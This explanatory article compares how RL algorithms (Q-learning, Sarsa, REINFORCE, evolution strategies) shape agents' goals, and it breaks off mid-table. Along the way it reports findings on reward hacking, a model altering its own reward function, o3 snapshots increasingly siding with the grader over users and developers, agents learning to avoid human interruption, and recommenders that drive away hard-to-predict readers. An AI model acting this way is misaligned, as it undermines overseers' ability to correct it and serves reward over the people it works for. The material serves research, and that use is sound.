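# Experiments comparing the goals that different learning algorithms acquire from the same reward

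## The question and the algorithms being compared

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a rule assigns a score, called the reward, to what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high scores become more frequent. Researchers have invented many such algorithms and usually compare them on speed, stability and final score. A smaller body of experiments bears on whether two algorithms that receive the same reward produce agents that pursue different goals.

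Suppose two agents are trained in mazes where they receive a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 for everything else, and the cheese is always in the top right corner. One agent estimates how much reward each move leads to and corrects the estimate after every step. The other waits until the end of a run and, if the run succeeded, makes every move in it more probable. After enough practice, both go straight to the cheese and get the same score. If the cheese is then moved to the bottom left, an agent might follow it or go to the top right corner, where the cheese used to be. The reward doesn't determine which, because both habits received the same reward throughout training. The update rule might determine it, but so might the random numbers at the start of training or the shape of the network, and most of the difficulty is in separating these influences.

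Whether the learning algorithm affects an agent's goals matters to anyone who has to predict what a trained system will do outside its training. Designers write the reward and can read it, but they mostly choose the algorithm for efficiency. If the algorithm also shapes what the agent pursues, a reward that produced a well-behaved agent under one algorithm may produce a different agent under another, and researchers would have to check how each system learned before applying findings from small agents to large systems. If the algorithm makes no difference, they can run their experiments with whichever one is most efficient.

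### Reward, goal and proxy

The *reward function* is the rule that gives a number to each outcome in training, and a fair comparison uses the same one for every algorithm. The *policy* is the agent's mapping from what it observes to what it does. A *goal* is harder to define, but here it means the outcome an agent competently steers towards. Experimenters infer it from the agent's behaviour in situations where the candidate outcomes no longer coincide. The agent need not represent that outcome explicitly, but it must be competent. If an agent bumps into walls once the cheese in its maze has moved, it has lost its skill, and its behaviour is no evidence of a goal.

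A *proxy* is a feature that accompanies reward in training but may not do so later, such as the top right corner. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system competently pursues a proxy instead of the rewarded outcome after the situation changes. In the standard example, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level because the coin was always there. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) pairs this with a medical example that doesn't involve reinforcement learning, a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. A *probe*, such as moving the cheese, is a test situation absent from training in which different goals produce different behaviour.

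### Two senses of credit assignment

Credit assignment is the part of a learning algorithm that determines which earlier actions, or which connections in a network, a reward strengthens or weakens. Assigning credit to actions is a separate task from assigning it to connections, but writers often use "credit assignment" for either without specifying which.

Credit across time is assigned to actions. In 1961 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky observed that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as learning how much an action influenced an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They illustrate it with a small decision tree in which the agent picks one of two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines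 whether it reaches the reward. An ideal method would credit only that choice, while a crude one strengthens every action that came before the reward and relies on many repetitions for the irrelevant actions to cancel out.

Assigning credit across the network means determining which connections to change when an action, such as "turn right", is to be strengthened. The choice matters because strengthening connections that respond to cheese has different consequences in a new maze from strengthening connections that respond to corners. Nearly all current systems use backpropagation, which works back through the layers of the network to compute how a slight change to each connection would alter the output. Local plasticity rules, which some researchers propose as closer to what brains do, change a connection using only the signals available at that connection and, at most, a broadcast reward.

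An experimenter can vary how an algorithm assigns credit over time or how it assigns credit over connections, while keeping the other fixed. For example, Q-learning and REINFORCE assign credit over time differently, even when both use backpropagation in the same network. To vary credit over connections instead, the experimenter can compare backpropagation with a local rule that receives the same reward signal.

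### Five update rules

In the rules below, $s$ is the agent's state, $a$ is its action, $r$ is the reward it then receives, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how large each correction is. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The rules for Q-learning, Sarsa, REINFORCE and actor-critic follow the textbook presentation in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

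**Q-learning** is a value-based method: it learns how much reward each action leads to and then picks the highest. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

The update moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action that seems available in the next state. Murphy works through an example with a corridor of three squares, a reward of 1 at the far end, a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. The reward affects estimates one square further back with each run. After the first run, only the last square's estimate has changed, to 1. The middle square's estimate reaches 0.9 after the second run, and the first square's reaches 0.81 after the third.

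**Sarsa** differs in a single term:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, which may not be the best one. Agents in training make random moves to explore. Sarsa's estimates include the reward lost to those moves, while Q-learning's do not.

**REINFORCE** is a policy-gradient method, which stores no estimates of value and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. At the end of a run it applies

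$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \gamma^t G_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step $t$, $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end. The rule makes each action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. In Murphy's corridor the agent's first run takes five moves, one of them a step backwards. REINFORCE would give all five the same push, $0.9^4$ or about 0.66, including the step backwards. Over many runs such accidents average out, but an agent has only so many runs.

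An **actor-critic** method adds a learned predictor of reward, the critic $V$, to the policy, which takes the name of actor:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \gamma^t \delta_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The quantity $\delta_t$ measures how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted, and it also corrects the critic. In the corridor, with a critic that starts at zero, the first run strengthens only the final move, and credit reaches the earlier squares later through the critic's predictions. Once the critic associates a proxy feature with reward, an action that leads to that feature gains strength before any reward has arrived. PPO, probably the best-known algorithm of this kind, adds a limit on how far one update can move the policy.

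**Evolution strategies** ignore the individual steps. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, make $n$ copies of the agent, add random noise $\epsilon_i$ of size $\sigma$ to all the parameters of each copy, let each play a whole episode, and record its total reward $F_i$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \epsilon_i$$

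The rule, with learning rate $\alpha$, moves the parameters towards the random changes that scored well. It doesn't identify which action earned the reward, and it doesn't use backpropagation. A copy that wanders about the corridor before arriving scores 1, the same as a copy that walks straight there.

| Algorithm | What it adjusts | Reward information in one update | Experience it can learn from |
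|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimated value of each action | One reward, plus its own best estimate for the next state | Anyone's, including old records |
| Sarsa | Estimated value of each action | One reward, plus its estimate for the action it takes next | Its own current behaviour |
| REINFORCE | Probability of each action | All reward from the action to the end of the run | Its own current behaviour |
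| Actor-critic (basic form, PPO) | Probability of each action, and a predictor | Reward measured against the critic's prediction | Its own current behaviour |
| Evolution strategies | All parameters together | One total per run | Fresh runs of altered copies |

These differences affect how agents behave. When Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk, evolution strategies found gaits, such as walking sideways or backwards, that never appeared with TRPO, a policy-gradient method and a forerunner of PPO. But a gait is only a way of collecting the reward, and the experiment did not test whether the walkers had different goals. The result supports only the weaker claim that the algorithm can affect which of several rewarded behaviours an agent finds.

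Any such comparison needs to account for the discount factor. The other four rules normally include one, but evolution strategies can work without it, which Salimans and colleagues count as an advantage. Two agents can therefore share a reward function but weight late rewards differently in their updates, so their algorithms differ in what they maximise as well as in how they assign credit.

### Whose experience, and with or without a model

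The last column of the table corresponds to the standard division between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from what the agent's current policy does. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from any record of states, actions and rewards, including the agent's older behaviour or human demonstrations. DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning that became famous for playing Atari games, is off-policy because it stores past experience and learns from random samples of it.

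On-policy and off-policy algorithms learn from different experience, which makes it harder to compare the goals they acquire. An on-policy agent that happens to favour the right-hand wall early on will gather more experience of that wall, while an off-policy agent keeps learning from older and more varied experience. If the two then pursue different things, the difference may come entirely from their experience and not from the credit rule.

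All five algorithms are *model-free*. OpenAI's tutorial *Kinds of RL Algorithms* (2018) defines a model as a function that predicts the next state and the reward. A *model-based* agent has or learns such a function and can use it to plan, testing possible actions in the model before acting in the world. AlphaZero, which played chess and Go, worked this way. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also separates model-based from model-free methods, and divides the model-free ones into value-based methods and methods that optimise the policy directly. *Kinds of RL Algorithms* notes that the divisions are not clean, because some algorithms learn both a policy and action values, and Q-learning and policy optimisation are equivalent under certain conditions. "Value-based against policy-gradient" is therefore a rough label for several differences, and an experiment that swaps one named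 algorithm for another changes all of them at once.

### Why finite training leaves room for a difference

An agent that maximized reward in every possible situation would go to the cheese wherever it was, regardless of which update rule trained it. Two such agents could differ only in choosing between actions that earn equal reward. Real training covers only a limited set of situations, and many policies earn the same reward in them. Something other than the reward, perhaps the update rule, must therefore determine which of these policies the agent learns.

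The conditions for perfect optimisation are strict. According to Murphy, Q-learning with a table of estimates requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often while the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. If a neural network replaces the table, the estimates may never settle. Policy-gradient methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

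### The dispute over reward as a target

Much of the interest in the question comes from an argument about whether trained agents end up pursuing reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that in general they do not. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. His argument is based on how reward changes an agent during training. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, and these mostly concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button controls its own updates, but no past update has strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so knowing this gives the robot no reason to press it.

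One reply is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that reach red objects. He also argues that convergence theorems don't support the opposing view, because they require an agent to try everything, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

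Turner thought the choice of algorithm might affect what an agent comes to value. He thought the training set-up would "substantially affect which values tend to be grown", and that some algorithm could exist that does produce reward optimizers. In September 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which leaves open what value-based and model-based agents come to pursue.

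Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments on the essay that in a system that understands the world well, a rule like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform "try to complete the task". He expected gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, to select the reward rule over time. Partial exploration, he argued, would save Turner's conclusion only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent's first few successes may attach it to the task, to reward, or to both, and that a capable agent already attached to the task may then avoid experiences that would change this. They disagree partly about how long and how effective training will be. If Christiano is right, differences between algorithms should shrink as training improves, whereas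 on Byrnes's view an early attachment could last.

Other critics object to the restriction to model-free methods. A planning agent whose model predicts reward can choose actions because of the predicted reward, so reward, or at least an estimate of it, enters the decision. Model-free training also does not guarantee a model-free result. Suppose that one of two levers gives reward, and that the reward occasionally switches to the other lever. A simple network without memory, trained with REINFORCE while the left lever gives reward, will keep pulling left after a switch until further training slowly changes its behavior. A network with memory that receives its own past rewards as input, and has trained through many switches, can change levers after a few failures without any change to its connections. REINFORCE has then produced a network that runs its own learning procedure and tracks where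 the reward is. This seems to be the more damaging objection, because it means that the training algorithm alone does not determine whether reward enters the network's decisions. The network's memory and the variety of its training tasks also matter, so an experimenter has to hold both fixed.

In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, from acting for the sake of the reward signal. He argues that the many known cases of cheating are unintended solutions, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he withdraws one of his original arguments, which assumed that agents would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models have read about reward before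 reinforcement learning begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds a reason to expect reward-seeking, which is that it is a simple goal that achieves high reward without unnecessary reasoning about means.

Højmark and colleagues then measured something close to the disputed quantity. They took successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style while the user or the developer prefers its opposite; in the other's, these preferences are reversed. The gap between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. The gap in the grader's favour trended upward over training, while the gaps in comparisons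 between other authorities stayed close to zero. In the late snapshot, whether the model kept a promise to a supervisor also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

That counts against a confident reading of the 2022 essay, at least for language models. It does not refute Turner's claim about what agents *primarily* value, because the measure cannot distinguish a model that cares about the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. The study also varied how long one model had trained, not the learning algorithm, so it cannot show whether another way of assigning credit would have produced less of this tendency.

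### Credit assignment and human values

A parallel dispute concerns people. Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, holds that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that form through past reward events and become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time together. Those thoughts come more readily the next time the friend is near. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, describes the aim as explaining how an agent's reinforcement schedule systematically relates to the values it learns, in machines as well as people.

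Sceptics give more weight to what is innate. Christiano, in his exchange with Byrnes, doubted that reinforcement learning on a built-in reward could explain the fear of death or parents' wish for their children to succeed, and thought that other processes in the brain have a massive effect on what people pursue. Others point to twin studies, which find that attitudes as specific as political ones are partly heritable. Shard theorists can accept much of this, since genes may set what counts as rewarding and how well each region of the brain learns while people still learn the values themselves from experience.

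Observing people is unlikely to settle the question, since nobody can raise two children with the same brain and experiences but different rules for assigning credit. That comparison is nearly possible with artificial agents. If credit assignment shapes goals the way shard theorists claim, then changing the credit rule while holding the network, reward and experience fixed should change what an agent pursues when proxies for reward that coincided in training no longer do.

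## Q-learning, Sarsa and evolution strategies when actions are altered

Q-learning and Sarsa differ in a single term, and Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example is the usual demonstration that this term matters. An agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Both algorithms receive the same rewards and explore by making a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

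The random moves explain the difference. An agent beside the cliff has four possible moves, one of which goes over the edge, so exploration sends it over on about 2.5% of its steps there. It loses 2.5 points per step on average from these falls, not counting the walk back, whereas staying one row further away adds two steps to the whole journey. Q-learning leaves this loss out of its estimate for the edge route. A fall lowers its estimate for the move "down" in that square, but the estimate for entering the square depends on the best next move, which is to carry on to the right. Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes next, so some of its updates for entering the square include a fall. The Sarsa agent stays away from the edge and collects more reward during training than the Q-learning agent, which keeps falling off.

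Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, give a precise account of what an agent should do if it knows that it will sometimes move at random. Suppose a random move replaces its choice with probability $\alpha$. The best policy for such an agent is the ordinary best policy for a slightly different problem, in which choosing action $a$ in state $s$ earns

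$$r_\alpha(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,r(s,a) + \alpha\,r_0(s)$$

where $r_0(s)$ is the average reward of a random move, and the chances of reaching each next state mix in the same way. In this second problem the cautious route is correct. In the original problem the edge is correct. So neither agent on the cliff has made a mistake, and they have solved different problems.

On the cliff, the difference can be temporary. If the random moves fade out during training, the two problems become the same and both algorithms end up walking along the edge. The difference lasts only if something other than exploration keeps changing the agent's actions.

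### Interruptions

A person who sometimes takes over can alter an agent's actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying earns a larger reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside. Half of the robot's trips then earn nothing, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody changed the reward or wanted it to stop carrying boxes.

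Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy by another one, rather than as an event in the world, like rain. An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, after enough training, the agent acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of agents, puts the condition more plainly, requiring that the policy the agent eventually learns have the same expected value whether or not interruptions occurred in training.

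Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property, as long as interruptions still let the agent keep trying every action. They showed that Sarsa lacks it with a two-state problem in which the better route is worth 2 to an agent that nobody interrupts. If interruptions occur at least half the time, that route is worth at most 1.75, while the other route, which avoids them, is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns the values that include interruptions, so it chooses the other route. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change. Their version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the interruption forced. They left open whether a similar fix exists for methods that search directly for a good policy, such as policy-gradient methods.

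### Environments that alter actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, turned this into a general theory and tested it on four algorithms. A standard reinforcement-learning problem, or Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount and a rule for how actions lead to new states. It takes for granted that the agent's chosen action is the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt add one more component,

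$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which is the probability that action $a$ actually happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary environment this equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability with which the agent chooses $a$. In an altered one it may be anything. A robot with a worn motor may turn left when its policy picks right. A safety filter may block some moves. Engineers may compress a policy to fit on cheap hardware, and the compressed copy may choose differently from the original. Exploration noise counts too, which makes the cliff a special case.

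The *chosen* policy $\pi$ can now differ from the *executed* policy, which is what the agent does after its actions are altered.

A small example shows why this matters. An agent chooses between a detour and a shortcut. The detour gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The shortcut gives a reward of 1 and leads to a choice between a winning move, which gives 10, and a losing move, which gives 0. But half the time, the environment replaces the winning move with the losing one. There is no discounting.

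Q-learning keeps separate estimates for the winning and losing moves, and each reward updates the estimate for the move that was executed. When the environment swaps the moves, the resulting 0 goes to the losing move. The estimate for the winning move stays at 10, correctly, since that move does pay 10 whenever it happens. Q-learning then values the shortcut at 1 plus the best available next move:

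$$1 + \max(10, 0) = 11$$

That is more than the detour's 10, so the agent takes the shortcut and earns 6 on average. More practice won't help, because no experience contradicts its estimates.

Sarsa, in its usual form, updates the shortcut with the move that really came next. Half the time that was the winning move and half the time the losing one:

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 6$$

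So it takes the detour. Evolution strategies also choose the detour, but by a cruder method. They compare only total rewards, and copies of the agent that take the detour get 10 per run, compared with an average of 6 for copies that take the shortcut.

### Three objectives that come apart

The example can be stated exactly in general terms. Each algorithm is meant to produce a final policy that satisfies a certain condition, and Langlois and Everitt compared three of these conditions.

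*Total return* asks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, measured on what actually happens:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

Evolution strategies have this objective. It doesn't depend on any assumptions about how the environment works, so altering an action is one more thing that affects the score.

*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. It asks for estimates that satisfy

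$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

together with a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate. $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The term $P_A$ appears nowhere in this equation. Its solution is therefore the best policy for an environment without any alterations, even if the agent has never experienced such an environment. The proof takes two lines, but Langlois and Everitt count it among their more significant results.

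The *value of the executed policy* replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that will really occur:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\, Q(s',a')$$

Again the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. This is the objective of ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa. They also define Virtual Sarsa, which draws $a'$ from the chosen policy $\pi$ instead and is effectively the same as Safe Sarsa. Once its policy settles on picking the actions with the highest estimates, Virtual Sarsa satisfies the same condition as Q-learning, and $P_A$ drops out again.

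In an ordinary environment, all of these objectives have the same optimal policies, which is why textbooks can treat the algorithms as different ways of finding them. When actions are altered, the objectives have different solutions.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for alterations at later steps but not for any alteration of the action it is choosing now, so its two conditions sometimes cannot both hold. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with three actions. The first gives a reward of 2 and the second a reward of −2. The third gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the agent picks it with certainty, the environment substitutes the second action. As long as the agent sometimes does something else, the third action has the highest value, at least 2.8 with their discount of 0.9. Once the agent commits to the third action, its value drops to −0.8, so the agent cannot settle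 on any policy.

### What the algorithms converge to

An algorithm might never reach the possible end point that its objective describes, so Langlois and Everitt proved convergence for the versions that store their estimates in a table. All three value-based algorithms share the form of Sarsa's update and differ only in where the next action $a'$ comes from. The general theorem is that if the rule for picking $a'$ stabilizes over time, the learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule, and a matching solution exists, then that solution is unique and the estimates converge to it.

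Q-learning converges to the correct values for the environment without alterations if the agent experiences every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also gradually stops exploring. Under both conditions, Empirical Sarsa converges to the values of the executed policy whenever such a solution exists.

In an ordinary environment, an agent can meet the requirement to experience every action by making occasional random moves, but an environment that alters actions can override those moves too. In the fork example, if the environment replaced the winning move every time, Q-learning would never experience it and the theorem would no longer apply. No comparable theorem guarantees that evolution strategies will find the best policy, because they search locally and can get stuck in a local optimum.

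### Whisky and gold

The best-known test is in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid environments for studying safety problems. In one environment, an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a gold coin, which gives it 50 points and ends the run. A flask of whisky stands on the way, and a sensible agent walks around it. Drinking the whisky gives the agent 5 points but raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves at random most of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold.

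Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, in this environment, first with its Q-learning update and then with Sarsa's. Both versions used the same small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and trained for a million steps. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, while the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. This is an unusually clean comparison of algorithms because only one part of the update changes, not the reward or the network. It shows less about how much results vary by chance, because the experimenters trained with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

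Langlois and Everitt repeated the test with tables instead of networks, on a grid four squares wide and two high. After the agent drank, a random move replaced its choice with 90% probability. On a grid this small, a drunk agent might reach the gold fairly quickly by chance, so they biased the random moves away from it, with 40% each for down and left and 10% each for up and right. Their evolution strategy was UH-CMA-ES, a variant designed for noisy scores that adapts the shape of its random perturbations.

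Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did not. The paper's main text reports 15 runs per algorithm and 100 million training steps, but its appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. The instructions Langlois published with the code in *MAMDP Experiments* also specify 10 runs. The discrepancy matters little because, according to the appendix, every run of a given algorithm ended with the same behaviour.

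| Algorithm | Type | Next action in the update | Value of the shortcut in the fork example | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | The one with the highest estimate | 11 | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | Drawn from the chosen policy | 11 | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | The one executed | 6 | No |
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | None; uses the run's total reward | 6 | No |

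The paper also includes environments with a supervisor, where only the algorithms that account for alterations responded to supervision.

The whisky test remains in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses it and four of the other gridworlds to test an agent that receives a written description of its surroundings. The description calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 but leaves out its effect on later moves, so the agent has to discover that effect from experience.

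### Why "on-policy against off-policy" fails as an explanation

Leike and colleagues explained their result by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. They argued that an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning is designed to "learn what is the best policy if it could be followed". It concludes that a drunken agent should walk straight to the gold, and it values drinking the whisky as if the agent could then do so reliably, though it almost never can. An on-policy algorithm learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including its stumbles, and adapts.

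In all four cases, we can predict the behaviour from whether the value of drinking depends on the actions that really occurred after the drink. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning explains Q-learning reasonably well, but it doesn't explain Virtual Sarsa, which drinks even though it is on-policy because the action in its update comes from the agent's current policy. If this distinction determined the behaviour, Virtual Sarsa should have behaved like Empirical Sarsa.

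A detail in the original experiment supports this reading. Leike and colleagues deliberately switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the real rewards of several steps before using an estimate. They note that with three-step sums the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, and they describe this as partly on-policy behaviour. The result fits the later explanation at least as well, because a three-step sum reflects whatever the agent actually did in those steps, including random moves. Part of the reward lost by drinking therefore affects the update, even though the algorithm is still a form of Q-learning.

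The result also depends on which action's estimate the reward updates. In all these versions of Q-learning, it updates the estimate for the action that was executed. If it updated the estimate for the action that the agent *chose*, the value of the winning move in the fork example would include the effect of the swaps and fall to 5. The shortcut's value would fall to 6, and Q-learning would take the detour. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky example. Recording the chosen action makes the alteration part of how the environment responds, so both Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would learn to walk around the flask. This works only if the alteration depends on what the agent chooses in its current state, and not on other parts of the policy, such as what the agent would do in another state.

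Q-learning and Sarsa are each names for several procedures, and two Q-learning programs can make opposite decisions because they log different actions. "Q-learning drinks and Sarsa doesn't" is therefore too coarse a summary, and anyone comparing algorithms has to report which action each program logs. Leike and colleagues encountered this issue in another of their environments, where they had to change their code so that Rainbow would learn from the executed action when something overrode its choice.

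### A case that separates Sarsa from evolution strategies

Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy both avoid the whisky, but a further experiment in the appendix of Langlois and Everitt distinguishes them. The agent chooses one of three levers, which give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the run ends. The environment can change the agent's choice, and it favours the levers that the agent's policy makes least likely. An agent that always chooses the best lever gets it only about 2% of the time, and gets each of the other two about 49% of the time.

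Across 100 runs per algorithm, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to pick the best lever every time, and earned −0.46 on average. Empirical Sarsa fails here because it does not account for changes to its current action, and there are no later steps. The evolution strategy learned to put 65% of its probability on the worst lever, 33% on the middle one and 2% on the best. The environment then usually changed its choice to the best lever, and it earned 0.55.

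REINFORCE, which the other experiments left out, behaved differently from the other algorithms. It split its choices almost evenly between the best lever and the middle one and earned −0.54, less than any of them. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work. This gap matters because Turner limited his claims about reward to policy-gradient methods, and these results do not establish which problem such methods solve when the environment alters their actions.

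### A different goal or a different problem?

The Q-learning and Sarsa agents both assign 5 points to the whisky and 50 to the gold, and both have policies that point towards the gold after drinking. A simpler explanation for their different routes than a learned preference for whisky is that Sarsa accounts for how likely a drunken agent is to reach the gold, while Q-learning's update rule doesn't use that information.

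*Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies what a system is aiming at by changing how the world works and checking whether the system's policy adapts. For instance, a recommender system whose recommendations change when users become easier to influence can count as influencing them in a goal-directed way. Working through the same kind of test on paper for the fork shows that both agents respond to rewards, but only Sarsa responds to the alterations. If the detour's reward rises from 10 to 12, Q-learning takes the detour, as Sarsa already did. If the detour's reward stays at 10 and the frequency with which the environment swaps the winning move varies, Sarsa takes the shortcut when swaps happen less than 10% of the time and the detour when they happen more often. Q-learning takes the shortcut at every frequency below 100%.

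By the definition of a goal used so far, the experiments don't show that the algorithms produced different goals. The experiments involve no proxy. Langlois and Everitt tested the agents only in their training environments, and the agents' tables of estimates could not have generalised to new states anyway. A drunken agent moving at random also isn't competently pursuing any goal.

The differences between these algorithms persist as training gets longer and more effective. Christiano's argument about reward as a target suggested that they should shrink. The values Q-learning converges to do not account for alterations, so even unlimited training only makes the agent drink the whisky more consistently. The usual belief that reinforcement learning ends in reward-maximising behaviour depends on the assumption that the agent's chosen actions are the ones that happen, and only some algorithms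 build that assumption into their updates.

This also makes the agents' behaviour unusually predictable. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, also titled *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, the training algorithm alone was enough to predict what these agents would do, without any knowledge of how they represent the world. The same effect complicates experiments on goals, because if a robot's motors slip or a filter blocks some of its moves, a Q-learning agent and a Sarsa agent may behave differently for a reason unrelated to the goals they have acquired. The experimenter has to rule this out first, either by ensuring that chosen actions are always carried out or by building the alteration into the environment and recording the chosen action for every algorithm.

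## Short-sighted learners that pursued later reward

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether setting the discount factor to zero makes an agent *myopic*, meaning that it ignores future reward. It did for some algorithms but not for others, although the rewards were the same. Myopia can be useful for safety, because training then gives an agent no reason to change its surroundings to get more reward later. A discount of zero should produce myopia because every term for later reward drops out of the updates of Q-learning and REINFORCE, so an action is strengthened or weakened only by the reward at its own step.

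Krueger and colleagues' motivating example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, but also by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer in the data it later receives. Others are unwanted side effects, such as a narrower range of readers for a publisher who asked only for accurate predictions.

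### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. They call it *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

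In the news example, the incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm may hide this incentive, because nothing in training connects a recommendation with the later change in readership. Even when the incentive is revealed, the learner may not pursue it if the behaviour is too hard to learn.

The environment and the score determine whether an incentive is present, but the learning algorithm also affects whether it is revealed. An experimenter can therefore keep the reward fixed, change the algorithm and see whether the behaviour appears. If it doesn't, the incentive may be hidden, or the agent may have failed to learn. To rule out the second possibility, Krueger and colleagues made their tests so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed should have easily learned to pursue it.

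### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent is its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
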